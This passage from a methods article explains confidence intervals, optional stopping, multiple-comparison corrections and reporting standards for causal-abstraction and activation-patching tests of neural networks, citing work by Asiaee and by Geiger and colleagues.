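For $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $\sqrt{3.69/2000}=0.043$, so the interval runs from 0.817 to 0.903. The formula is conservative because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. If each score records only a match or a mismatch, a standard binomial interval would be roughly half as wide.

If the researcher checks the score as it comes in and stops when it looks good, the formula no longer applies. Asiaee's simplest remedy replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, which keeps the total probability of an error to at most $\delta$ however often the researcher checks. At 1,000 pairs, the interval then extends 0.095 on each side, from 0.765 to 0.955.

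Choosing the best of many locations also inflates its score. Geiger and colleagues tested 154 combinations of variable and layer in BERT. To allow for 154 fixed-size tests, a researcher can divide $\delta$ by 154, which widens the first interval from ±0.043 to ±0.066.

A more elaborate method narrows the interval when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it often cut the number of swaps needed to establish a given score by a factor of 10 to 30. In repeated simulations, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs. Asiaee says this rate never fell below the promised level. If so, the 93% figure must come from simulations with a lower target than the 95% used in the main experiments.

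All these intervals assume independent draws. A million pairs made from 1,000 sentences contain far less information than a million pairs of new sentences, so a formula that treats pairs that reuse sentences as independent will give an interval that is much too narrow.

A test's result applies only to the way its interventions were chosen. Asiaee compared a digit classifier with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two gave the same answer 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the single correct one, because each measures agreement at a different swap rate.

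A narrow interval around a score doesn't make the test valid. An untrained network tested with a flexible alignment could score close to 100% with a very narrow interval. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score accurately from establishing that it measures the mechanism. He also clips his patching scores to the range from 0 to 1. If half the patches score 0.5 and half score 1.5, the average is 1 before clipping and 0.75 after, and clipping removes the overshoot that Tanyel and Ayvaz look for.

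### What a report should state

- The prediction fixed before the run, the output measure, and the rival algorithms that predict a different result.
- The layer, position and size of the patched unit, and the source of the replacement values.
- How the researchers drew the pairs, and how many of the swaps should change the output.
- For a learned alignment, the kind of function, the training objective, and how the training and test inputs differ.
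- The network's own accuracy, and the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.
- How far the patched activations lie from natural ones.
- The scores for an untrained network, an unrelated location and arbitrary labels.
- The interval, the number of independent inputs, the rule for stopping, and every location and hypothesis tried, including those that failed.
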